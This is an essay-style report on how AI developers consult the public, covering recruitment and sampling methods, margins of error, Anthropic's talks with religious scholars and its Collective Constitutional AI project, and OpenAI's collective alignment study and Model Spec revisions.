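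A lone community representative on a project board faces all these difficulties. Mansbridge argued that a group needs several representatives for its internal differences to come out in discussion. If only one patient sits on the hospital's board, no other patient is there to disagree, and staff may assume that one patient's view is shared by all. If the hospital has only one seat, it can let a patients' association fill it, pay for time to consult the members before each meeting, and let the association replace its delegate.

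Advocacy groups have staff, experience and often a record of winning changes. Some answer to members who elect their leaders, but others answer mainly to donors. Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) uses the term "surrogate representation" for politicians acting for people who live outside their districts and so cannot vote them out. Many advocacy groups likewise speak for people who cannot remove them. One of the activists Ajmani and colleagues interviewed, the paid content moderator, was campaigning for other refugees who had moderated violent material, and had set up a support group for them. She shared their experience, and they could tell her through the group when she got something wrong. Although nobody had elected her, she had a stronger claim to speak for them than many formal delegates have.

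Experts know things that the people affected may not. An emergency physician can tell the hospital which errors kill people, and a pediatrician can explain how illness looks in children too young to describe it. Experts can therefore give good evidence about the interests of people who can't take part. But people's wishes can differ from their interests, and a physician who has never waited eight hours with a sick child may underestimate how hard that is. For small children, the hospital could hear from parents, pediatric nurses, and teenagers who remember their own visits, and ask each to separate what they saw from what they infer.

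Park (2025), who leads inclusion research at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI* that stakeholders' demands are as likely to conflict as to converge and that some voices may end up with priority. If an organizer hasn't established whom each person speaks for, it can easily give priority to whoever agrees with it.

### Anthropic's dialogues with scholars and clergy

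Anthropic's recent talks with religious and philosophical thinkers show what experts can contribute to a general-purpose model and where their authority ends. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in the fall of 2025, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune. In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders spent two days at the company's headquarters. They included clergy, theologians, academics and business professionals, according to Bryan's *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (2026). A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* counts more than a dozen such gatherings.

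Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that its first round of talks reached more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups through clergy, philosophers and other scholars. Fauria (2026) notes in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* that the company does not list the traditions. In the cases that Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes, Anthropic did not recruit through an open call. One participant received an e-mail, and another, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering unpublished research. Companies have ordinary reasons for such agreements, but a rabbi or theologian who signs one can't fully report back to a community, and the community can't judge what was said in its name.

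Anthropic hopes that the talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the behaviors it tests. It reports one concrete result, from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation in which the discussion kept returning to how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and when the researchers built it into the model's decision process, rates of misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests. The company gives no figures and says it does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. Still, few consultations can show that outsiders' knowledge led to an experiment on a model, as this one did. The scholars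 contributed their expertise without having to represent anybody.

Information also flowed from the organizer to the participants. Olah wanted to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's account of interviews with 20 thinkers involved in the effort, many arrived skeptical, many left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were converted. Participants who depend on the organizer for most of their technical information are poorly placed to act as a check on the organizer.

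Green recalls in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?* that some of those invited first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, but he found the staff sincere. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz thinks it may be more useful to judge what such companies do than whether they mean what they say. Sincerity also does not answer the objection that expertise in ethics is not a mandate. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection in a critique of Claude's constitution: "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". The point applies equally to the scholars whom the company consults about that document. A professor of Sikh thought can explain a tradition, but Sikhs did not appoint the professor to negotiate with Anthropic. Another person consulted, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints,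 is a senior leader with standing to speak for the church, but its members do not elect apostles, and many people who use Claude belong to no church.

Anthropic can fairly answer that it never presented its guests as delegates. It says it wants "careful, accumulated thinking" about how good character forms and is not trying to align Claude with any one tradition. The dialogues are a reasonable way to seek that knowledge, but it would be misleading for the company to cite them as evidence that the world's religions had approved Claude's values. *The Enlightened Absolutists* observes that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution and can rewrite it at any time, and the dialogues do not change that.

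The choice of guests also affects what Anthropic learns from these meetings. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that treating religion as a source of moral rules to extract favors scriptural, mainly Abrahamic faiths and distorts traditions that are not primarily systems of ethics in their followers' eyes. According to the Cosmos Institute, the meetings focused on what Claude should become and neglected what its users should remain able to do for themselves. When the essay's author asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, he said the company had not measured this. Anthropic plans to talk next to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. These are again mostly experts, except for the writers, whose work may be in the training data, and perhaps the civic institutions. A map like the hospital's would add people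 who rely on Claude every day and people whose jobs it changes.

### Simulating the people who are missing

Some researchers and companies have proposed using language models to fill such gaps. The organizer describes a person to the model, such as a 70-year-old woman with impaired sight, and asks it to answer as she would. This costs very little, and the simulated person is always available.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine a group would say than to what its members said, and they varied less than the members' did. Wang and colleagues trace both faults to training. Online text rarely states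 who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people, for example, from what others write about them as well as from what blind people write. Training also rewards likely answers, so models give fewer unusual ones, which a consultation needs if it is meant to gather knowledge.

The four models are now several generations old, and better methods have improved the results. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on many population groups' answers to thousands of survey questions. This reduced the gap between predicted and real distributions of opinion by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and the gains carried over to groups and surveys outside the training data. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans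 for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey. The model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But this method does little for people who are missing, because an organizer has to reach people to interview them.

Results for individuals are also uneven. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with simulated versions of themselves across 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. The simulations worked better for participants who were more educated, richer and politically moderate, and consultations seldom miss these people. An organizer also can't check a simulation of a missing group without finding some of its members, whom the organizer could then ask directly.

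William Agnew and colleagues raise the remaining objection in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), and greater accuracy would not answer it. They argue that replacing participants conflicts with the values that participation is supposed to serve, including representation and inclusion. If the purpose is to respect people's right to a say, even a perfect forecast of their answers would not fulfil it, just as a perfect opinion poll would not entitle a government to cancel an election. A simulated patient is not in the queue and loses nothing from a wrong score. It can't consent on behalf of a real patient, walk out, complain to a newspaper or come back a year later to ask what the hospital did with its advice. The hospital can also reword the prompt until it gets an answer it likes.

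Simulation can still help with preparation. The hospital could use it to find confusing questions in a draft survey, or to list objections its staff had not considered and then ask real patients about them. It should exclude simulated answers from any count of participants and label them as predictions wherever it publishes them.

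## Recruiting participants and seeing whom the sample leaves out

Once the hospital that wants to buy a triage model has mapped the affected groups, it has to find people to consult. It could put a notice on its website, buy answers from a survey company, draw names at random from a list of local addresses, or ask a patients' association to bring its members. The choice determines who is missing from the results and what the hospital can claim based on those results.

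### Four ways to find people

The cheapest method is an open invitation, which produces a self-selected sample, meaning people who chose to come forward. Anthropic recruited this way for one week in December 2025. People who had held a personal Claude account for at least two weeks might see a pop-up inviting them to a 10- to 15-minute interview (Anthropic, 2025). A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

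People who don't use Claude, or who had tried it and given up, never saw the pop-up. About 23,000 of the interviewees were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Individual accounts from such a sample can still show a developer uses it had never considered, but not how common those uses are. For example, a mute office worker in Ukraine described building a text-to-speech program with Claude to chat with friends almost live.

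Survey companies, which charge for each completed questionnaire, can provide a sample closer to a cross-section of the public. They keep panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward, and recruit from them to fill quotas, such as a fixed number of women over 65. YouGov, which runs such a panel, acknowledges that opt-in panels let almost anyone join and leave out people without web access. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) used YouGov's panel to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Quotas can't supply people whom the panel lacks. In Alaska, YouGov got 232 respondents against a target of about 1,000.

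A representative sample matches a defined population on stated characteristics but may differ from it in other ways. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested this in 2021 with 29,937 American adults, half from opt-in sources with quotas and half from panels whose members were invited at random. Pew compared their answers with official figures on 28 subjects, such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, the opt-in error was about 11 points, compared with 3.6 for the random panels.

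Pew attributes much of the opt-in error to people who barely read the questions. In the opt-in samples, 19% of those recorded as Hispanic answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. Pew owns one of the random panels. It did not name the survey companies, so readers cannot treat 5.8 points as the error of YouGov's panel in particular. But the result should worry an organizer who relies on a cheap panel to hear from minorities.

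With random selection, neither the organizer nor the volunteers choose who is invited. The panels in Pew's test recruited people by writing to addresses drawn from the postal service's list of American homes. Postage, reminders and time make this more expensive per person, so the samples are usually smaller. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 adults from such a panel about AI in June and July 2026. The method misses people without a fixed address and people who throw the letter away.

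Organizers also use random selection to choose participants for deliberation, in which people receive information and discuss a question before giving their views. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them at random within quotas, including one for how concerned they were about climate change, because worried people might otherwise have been overrepresented. An assembly on AI could set a similar quota for how often people use AI. Organizers who select participants this way can say that everyone on the list they drew from had a chance of being invited, but 110 people are too few for precise estimates of public opinion.

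None of these methods is good at finding undocumented patients or parents who have been through a child protection investigation. Community organizations can often reach such people, who already trust them. Working with an organization mostly takes staff time, but the organizer should also pay it, since its workers do the recruiting. This approach misses people outside the organization's network, and its leaders may not put forward members who disagree with them. There is little evidence on which methods work best for minorities. McKone Leonard (2024), in *Evaluating sampling methods for ethnic minorities*, notes that few studies have compared the methods directly.

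| Route | Whom it tends to miss | Main cost | What the organizer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Non-users, and people who don't see the notice or don't care | Publicity and analyzing the answers | These experiences and objections exist |
| Online panel with quotas | People who are offline or never join panels | A fee for each questionnaire | Roughly what the public thinks, if panel members resemble other people |
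| Random selection | People missing from the list or unwilling to reply | Postage, reminders, time | What share of the public holds a view, within a margin |
| Community organizations | People outside the network, critics of its leaders | Staff time, payment to the organization | What a particular group has been through |

An organizer can combine these routes but should report the results of each separately. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's current disclosure rules, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), require researchers to give the number of human responses from each source and to identify any AI-generated responses.

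### Pay, language, access and fatigue

However the organizer recruits, some of the people it invites can't afford to accept. A cleaner on an hourly wage may lose a shift to attend a consultation that a hospital manager attends during paid hours. Climate Assembly UK gave its members £150 for each weekend. Payment should cover preparation and travel as well as the meeting, and the organizer should check beforehand whether it would reduce anyone's welfare benefits. AAPOR requires researchers to state whether they paid participants, and how.

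Payment also attracts people who don't qualify. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who studies the integrity of online surveys, told Retraction Watch that fraud by humans is still a bigger problem than chatbots (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). The article covers a study by the survey company Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. The study's lead researcher said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. It is harder to deceive a patients' association that knows its members than to cheat on an online form, which is one more reason to pay the association to recruit.

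Language requirements can exclude people from the start. One of OpenAI's consultations, for example, required participants to read English. Anthropic's interviewer could switch to the participant's own language, which removes that barrier with little effort, but it worked only in writing, so it was of little use to people who can't read or type comfortably. Stairs, poor acoustics and a lack of childcare can also make it hard to take part in meetings. The hospital could offer telephone interviews and visits, and ask people what they need when it invites them.

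Small communities with visible problems face the opposite difficulty of being consulted too often. Tom Clark interviewed researchers for *'We're Over-Researched Here!'* (2008) and found that people tire of taking part when they see no change as a result, and when it takes too much of their time or money. Fatigue also narrows the sample, since the few who still accept end up speaking for everyone. Survey panels have a similar problem. Pew now invites only some of its panel to each survey and retires members from overrepresented groups. Organizers can't replace a small community this way, but they can read the records of earlier consultations before asking the same questions again, and tell people what came of their last answers.

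### What Anthropic would have learned from users alone

Anthropic's two studies took place within weeks of each other. The headline figure for fears about jobs was 22% in the interviews with Claude users and 64% in the survey of Americans. Because the two studies asked different questions, these figures don't show that Claude users are about a third as worried as Americans in general.

The interviewer first asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, allowing several per person, and found that 22% of people raised jobs or the economy. The survey instead showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to mark each one that concerned them and rate their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone in the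 top four points as worried. Someone who is slightly worried about jobs but mainly annoyed by a chatbot's mistakes would count as worried about jobs in the survey but might never mention them in an interview.

The two samples also came from different populations, but geography explains little of the gap. Only 25% of interviewees in North America raised jobs or the economy. The method of counting also matters a good deal. Claude found that 27% of interviewees were worried about unreliable AI when it classified answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when it counted substantive mentions anywhere in the same interviews. Even within the survey, Anthropic warns against comparing hopes with fears, because people could pick only three hopes but any number of fears.

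The survey allows a fair comparison between users and non-users because both groups answered the same question in the same weeks. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A consultation limited to daily work users would therefore have made the public look almost evenly split, when 64% of the whole sample was worried.

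On another question, 56% of all respondents were worried that people would become mentally dependent on AI, compared with only 46% of daily work users. A company that surveyed only these users could have reported that most people were not worried about dependency.

On regulation, by contrast, asking only heavy users would have made almost no difference. Of those who used AI daily both at work and privately, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. An organizer can't know in advance which questions will be like this one. These heavy users also trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than other people did. In the whole sample, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. People who distrust a company are presumably less likely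 to accept its invitation, so a company may reach more of them if an independent body invites them.

The heaviest users were more often young, male, urban and college-educated, and they may have been more optimistic before they started using AI, so the contrast between 54% and 70% doesn't show that using AI makes people less afraid. Education alone can't explain the gap, though, because worry about job loss rose with education and was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school.

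The interviews seem to show the opposite. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared interviewees by how many of their occupation's tasks people already do with Claude. Those in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Both findings can be true, because the survey compared users with non-users, while the interviews compared users with each other. But a company that had only the interviews might conclude that fear is concentrated among people such as software engineers, and direct its help to them. It would miss non-users, who were more worried in the survey.

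### Margins of error and small groups

Even a perfectly random sample can differ from the population by chance. The usual measure of this is the margin of sampling error, which ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) explains for readers of its polls:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of people asked. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so over many repeated random draws, about 19 results in 20 would fall within the margin of the true share. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points.

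A group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about 10 of those 1,000 people, and the same formula gives a margin of 31 points for that group. If five of the ten object to a system, the share of objectors in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even this range is only a rough guide, because the formula is less reliable with so few people. Researchers may therefore learn almost nothing about the group from an otherwise excellent survey. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* gives Muslims and Korean Americans as examples of groups for which a national sample of 1,000 is too small.

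Enlarging the whole sample is expensive, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. To reduce the small group's margin to 10 points, an organizer would need about 96 of its members, and therefore about 9,600 participants in all. A cheaper method is oversampling, in which the organizer invites more members of the small group than its share of the population calls for, then weights the responses to restore the right proportions overall. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a case in which researchers raised the number of Hispanic respondents from 291 to 543 while keeping the total at about 2,250.

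Suppose an organizer recruits 200 people from the group that makes up 1% of the population and 800 from everyone else. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| | Share of population | Number in sample | Share who object | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1% | 200 | 60% | 1 / 20 = 0.05 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 800 | 30% | 99 / 80 = 1.2375 |

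Without weights, 360 of the 1,000 participants object, or 36%. With weights, the 200 members of the small group count as 10 people and the others as 990, which lowers the estimate for the whole population to 30.3%. Oversampling the small group reduces its margin of error from 31 points to about 7. The margin for the whole population rises slightly, from 3.1 to 3.4 points, because unequal weights waste some of the information.

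Oversampling therefore gives the small group no extra influence on the overall figure. That is right if the question is what the country thinks. If the system affects this group more than others, the organizer should publish the group's 60% separately, because the overall figure doesn't show how the 200 people recruited from it answered.

The Public Record survey oversampled small states for the same reason. The formula gives a margin of error of 0.4 points for 51,993 people, but Anthropic reports 0.6, probably because of the weights. At least 2,717 respondents used AI every day at work, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap between them and non-users.

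The figure of 0.6 points is nonetheless misleadingly small. The formula assumes random selection, and ABC News states that no margin of sampling error can be calculated for opt-in internet panels. AAPOR's slightly more permissive rules allow measures of precision for such samples if researchers describe in detail the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions. Anthropic's account of its methodology does not do this. If the errors in this survey were similar to those Pew found in other opt-in samples, the real uncertainty would be several points. The 64% worried about job loss would probably still be a majority, but the 52% worried about misinformation might not be.

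### Why weighting cannot recover people who never answer

Weighting lets the people who answered a survey stand in for similar people who didn't. It fails when the two groups would answer differently. Suppose the hospital polls patients through its website and hears from only 20 people over 75, of whom 25% object to automated triage. It can give those 20 a higher weight so that older patients count in full, but its estimate for the age group will still be 25%. If half of all patients over 75 never go online, and 65% of that half object, the true figure is 45%.

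*Sampling I*, an online text on survey methods, gives a formula for this kind of error: the share of people the survey could not reach, multiplied by the difference between the reached and the unreached. For the hospital, that is 0.5 × (25 − 65), or −20 points. Asking another thousand website users would change neither term. In practice, the hospital doesn't know the 65% because it hasn't asked those people.

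The Public Record survey has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anthropic interviewed only people who use the internet but weighted the answers to match all US residents aged 16 and over, so people who are online represent those who are not. This could also affect the comparison between AI users and non-users, because someone who avoids AI but fills in online questionnaires may not be a typical non-user.

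Random invitations reduce the problem but don't remove it. All three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even after Pew adjusted the weights for volunteering and voter registration. People who agree to join a panel seem to be more active citizens than their neighbors, in ways those adjustments don't capture. A consultation about AI probably attracts the same kind of person.

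The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that polls should report a "total margin of error", which would cover these other errors as well as chance. This margin can be very wide when many people refuse to take part. If half of the people invited reply and 60% of them object, the true share of objectors could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the other half would have answered. Pollsters publish narrower ranges because they assume that people who don't reply resemble those who do.

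An organizer can test that assumption by calling or visiting a few dozen randomly chosen people who didn't reply. If their answers are similar to those already collected, the original result becomes more credible; if not, the hospital has found a difference that recruiting more volunteers would not have revealed.

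## Turning public input into rules for a language model

After an organizer consults people about a chatbot, someone has to turn their input, such as a wish that it "be honest" or a complaint about a preachy answer, into a line in a written specification or an instruction for training. Company staff usually do this after the participants have left. Developers have asked people to vote on principles, rank sample answers, and discuss the issues before giving a view, and each method gives the staff different material to work with.

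### Voting on principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers then trained a model on the resulting rules. They believe it was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

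The project relied on Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had published the year before. In its main stage, the model writes two answers to a request, and a model chooses between them using a principle from a list, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace annotators' judgments about which answer is less harmful, and the developer uses them like any other preference data. The list is in plain English, so people with no technical training can write one.

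Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers ranked the statements by a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest score among the statements they kept was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.70, so they excluded more than half of the statements that had passed moderation.

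Participants largely agreed with one another, and on a typical statement the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues think this suggests that participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. A simpler explanation is that general statements are easy to agree with. Most people would agree that a chatbot should be honest, but they may well disagree about whether it should tell a proud beginner that his novel is bad. The researchers acknowledge that people who share a principle can still differ over how to apply it.

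By the researchers' count, the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly 50% of their concepts. Anthropic's principles, many of which came from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, mostly described behavior to avoid, while more than half of the public's described behavior to encourage. The public's principles also placed more emphasis on objectivity and ease of understanding, and included one on adapting answers to people with disabilities.

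To find out whether these differences mattered, the team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random settings. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% correct for the public model, 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). They differed more on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when the accompanying text does not answer the question. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

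Human raters compared the models in conversation and found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the company's model came out 22 points ahead on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A lead of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons, and it was only just statistically significant. (The table of results labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the discussion treats it as harmlessness.)

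The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans in every political group. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often, as one would expect from rules that repeatedly call for impartiality. People evidently don't want a chatbot to adopt their opinions just because they hold them. Training a model to reproduce the public's poll answers would therefore not respect what these participants asked for.

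In other cases, the public model answered more readily. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote some of their test questions to bring out differences between the two constitutions, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference. The team also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. And since the team compared only one model of each kind, another pair might have produced a smaller or larger gap in bias.

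### Where the staff made the choices

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about how many decisions they made between the participants' statements and the finished model. The main ones were these:

| Step | What the team decided | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | To match US adults on age, gender, income and region, and exclude people unfamiliar with generative AI | Newcomers had no say, and the survey company's tools did not allow matching by race |
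| First statements | To start the vote with 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles | Early participants saw the company's ideas first |
| Moderation | To remove duplicates and offensive, unclear or irrelevant statements | Some proposals dropped out for technical reasons |
| Cut-off | To stop at 95 ideas | The length of the company's text set the length of the public's |
| Merging | To include each idea only once | Popular ideas carried no extra weight |
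| Rewording | To turn statements into instructions beginning "Choose the response that" | A wish about conduct became a rule for comparing two answers |
| Conflicts | To set no priorities among principles | The model had to make the trade-offs |

As a precaution, the researchers set the moderation criteria in advance, and three people merged similar statements independently before resolving their disagreements. The researchers think the first 21 statements had little influence, since participants ended up with 275 to vote on. Outsiders can check much of this because the team published the votes and its calculations.

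Other decisions are harder to defend as neutral. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many models can now send e-mail and operate other software, so the same proposal would raise a policy question, and a moderator who deleted it would be deciding that question for everyone else.

Merging duplicates also kept the public's constitution from giving some values extra weight through repetition. Anthropic's constitution repeated some ideas, with "harmless" appearing six times, and a training process that draws principles from a list applies repeated ideas more often. This difference may have contributed to the company's small lead on harmlessness.

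The experiment led to at least one recorded change in a product. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited this research as the source. The change reached a model with millions of users, but the company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt. It has since replaced the whole list of principles with the longer constitution on which it consulted scholars and clergy.

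### Ranking answers

In its largest published consultation, OpenAI asked people to rank chatbot answers rather than propose principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each request. The company chose requests on which people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. One of them, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini.

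Three of the four answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. Each participant worked through five to 20 requests, explained their rankings in writing, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

To compare the participants' views with the Model Spec, the researchers gave the document to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers accordingly. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

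If the 80% figure is the share of pairs that the person and the ranker put in the same order, the typical disagreement was small. Four answers form six pairs, so someone who differed from the ranker only by swapping two neighboring answers would score 83%, while someone who ranked at random would score 50% on average. But people also disagree with one another, and without knowing how much, one can't tell whether 80% is close to the best that any single set of rules could achieve.

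The ranker is also an imperfect proxy for the Spec. OpenAI admits that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like. One test would be to have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the Spec.

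### From disagreements to amendments

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the text. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, then proposed amendments. The ranker re-ranked the answers under each amended text, and the system kept the amendments that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. The researchers ran this both on large batches of conversations and on one conversation at a time, and the two approaches produced largely overlapping proposals.

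This procedure can handle far more responses than a person could read. But it selects amendments by their effect on one particular ranker, so an amendment may make the ranker agree with participants without expressing what they meant. OpenAI also warns that a different underlying model could give different results.

In the other version, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. This was slower but caught things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognize an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

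OpenAI staff then reviewed every proposal against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the study could not measure. OpenAI had said that proposals to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Many of the proposals clarified ambiguous wording in the Spec, whose principles already fitted what the participants wanted.

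OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted amendment, which concerned political material for a broad audience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI refused to let the model tailor such material to particular people by default because of the risk of targeted persuasion. It also postponed a change on erotica.

The refusal is easy to defend. A participant who reads one persuasive message sees a user getting help with writing, while the company has to consider what happens when someone requests a million of them. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, for example when they rated erotica without having to think about children's safety. But OpenAI could have explained these risks to the participants and asked them again. Instead, staff assumed that the risks outweighed the public's answer, without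 giving participants a chance to agree or object.

The same applies to the amendments that succeeded. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it concedes that its interpretation may not match what they intended. This would have been fairly easy to fix. The company already had about 1,000 people who had thought about the issues, and it could have shown each of them the old wording, the new wording and an answer written under each. OpenAI also concedes that an update process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find such parts hard to interpret.

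### Public input in later versions of the Model Spec

The study led to changes in the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit "public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process" for several improvements in the version of September 12, 2025, but don't list them individually. OpenAI had also reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, that pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes in an earlier version.

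The notes on the next three updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, do not mention a public consultation. The note on the larger revision of October 29, 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention one either. That revision reorganized the document around five values, including honesty, care and faithfulness to what people intend, and removed most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

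A rule change may have drawn on public input even if a short note about it doesn't mention any. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate attempts to gather democratic input. But outsiders have difficulty connecting a particular change with a particular source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an entry from the October change log: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Users can now explicitly override this rule about limiting unintended effects, but the entry doesn't show whether users, engineers or lawyers wanted the change.

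Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, finds the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. But he objects to the removal of instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which he does not consider matters of style. The public might also disagree with a company's editors about whether a rule concerns style or values.

It is clearer that OpenAI has the final say. Anyone who works there can propose changes to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves them. "Stakeholders" here means the company's own departments, such as research, product, policy and legal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, after the latest revision, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work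 within the limits set by both. This still places the public on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

### Publishing a draft for comment

Microsoft chose a more traditional method in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was looking for feedback on the draft. An announcement linked from Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* describes the exercise as a "public consultation".

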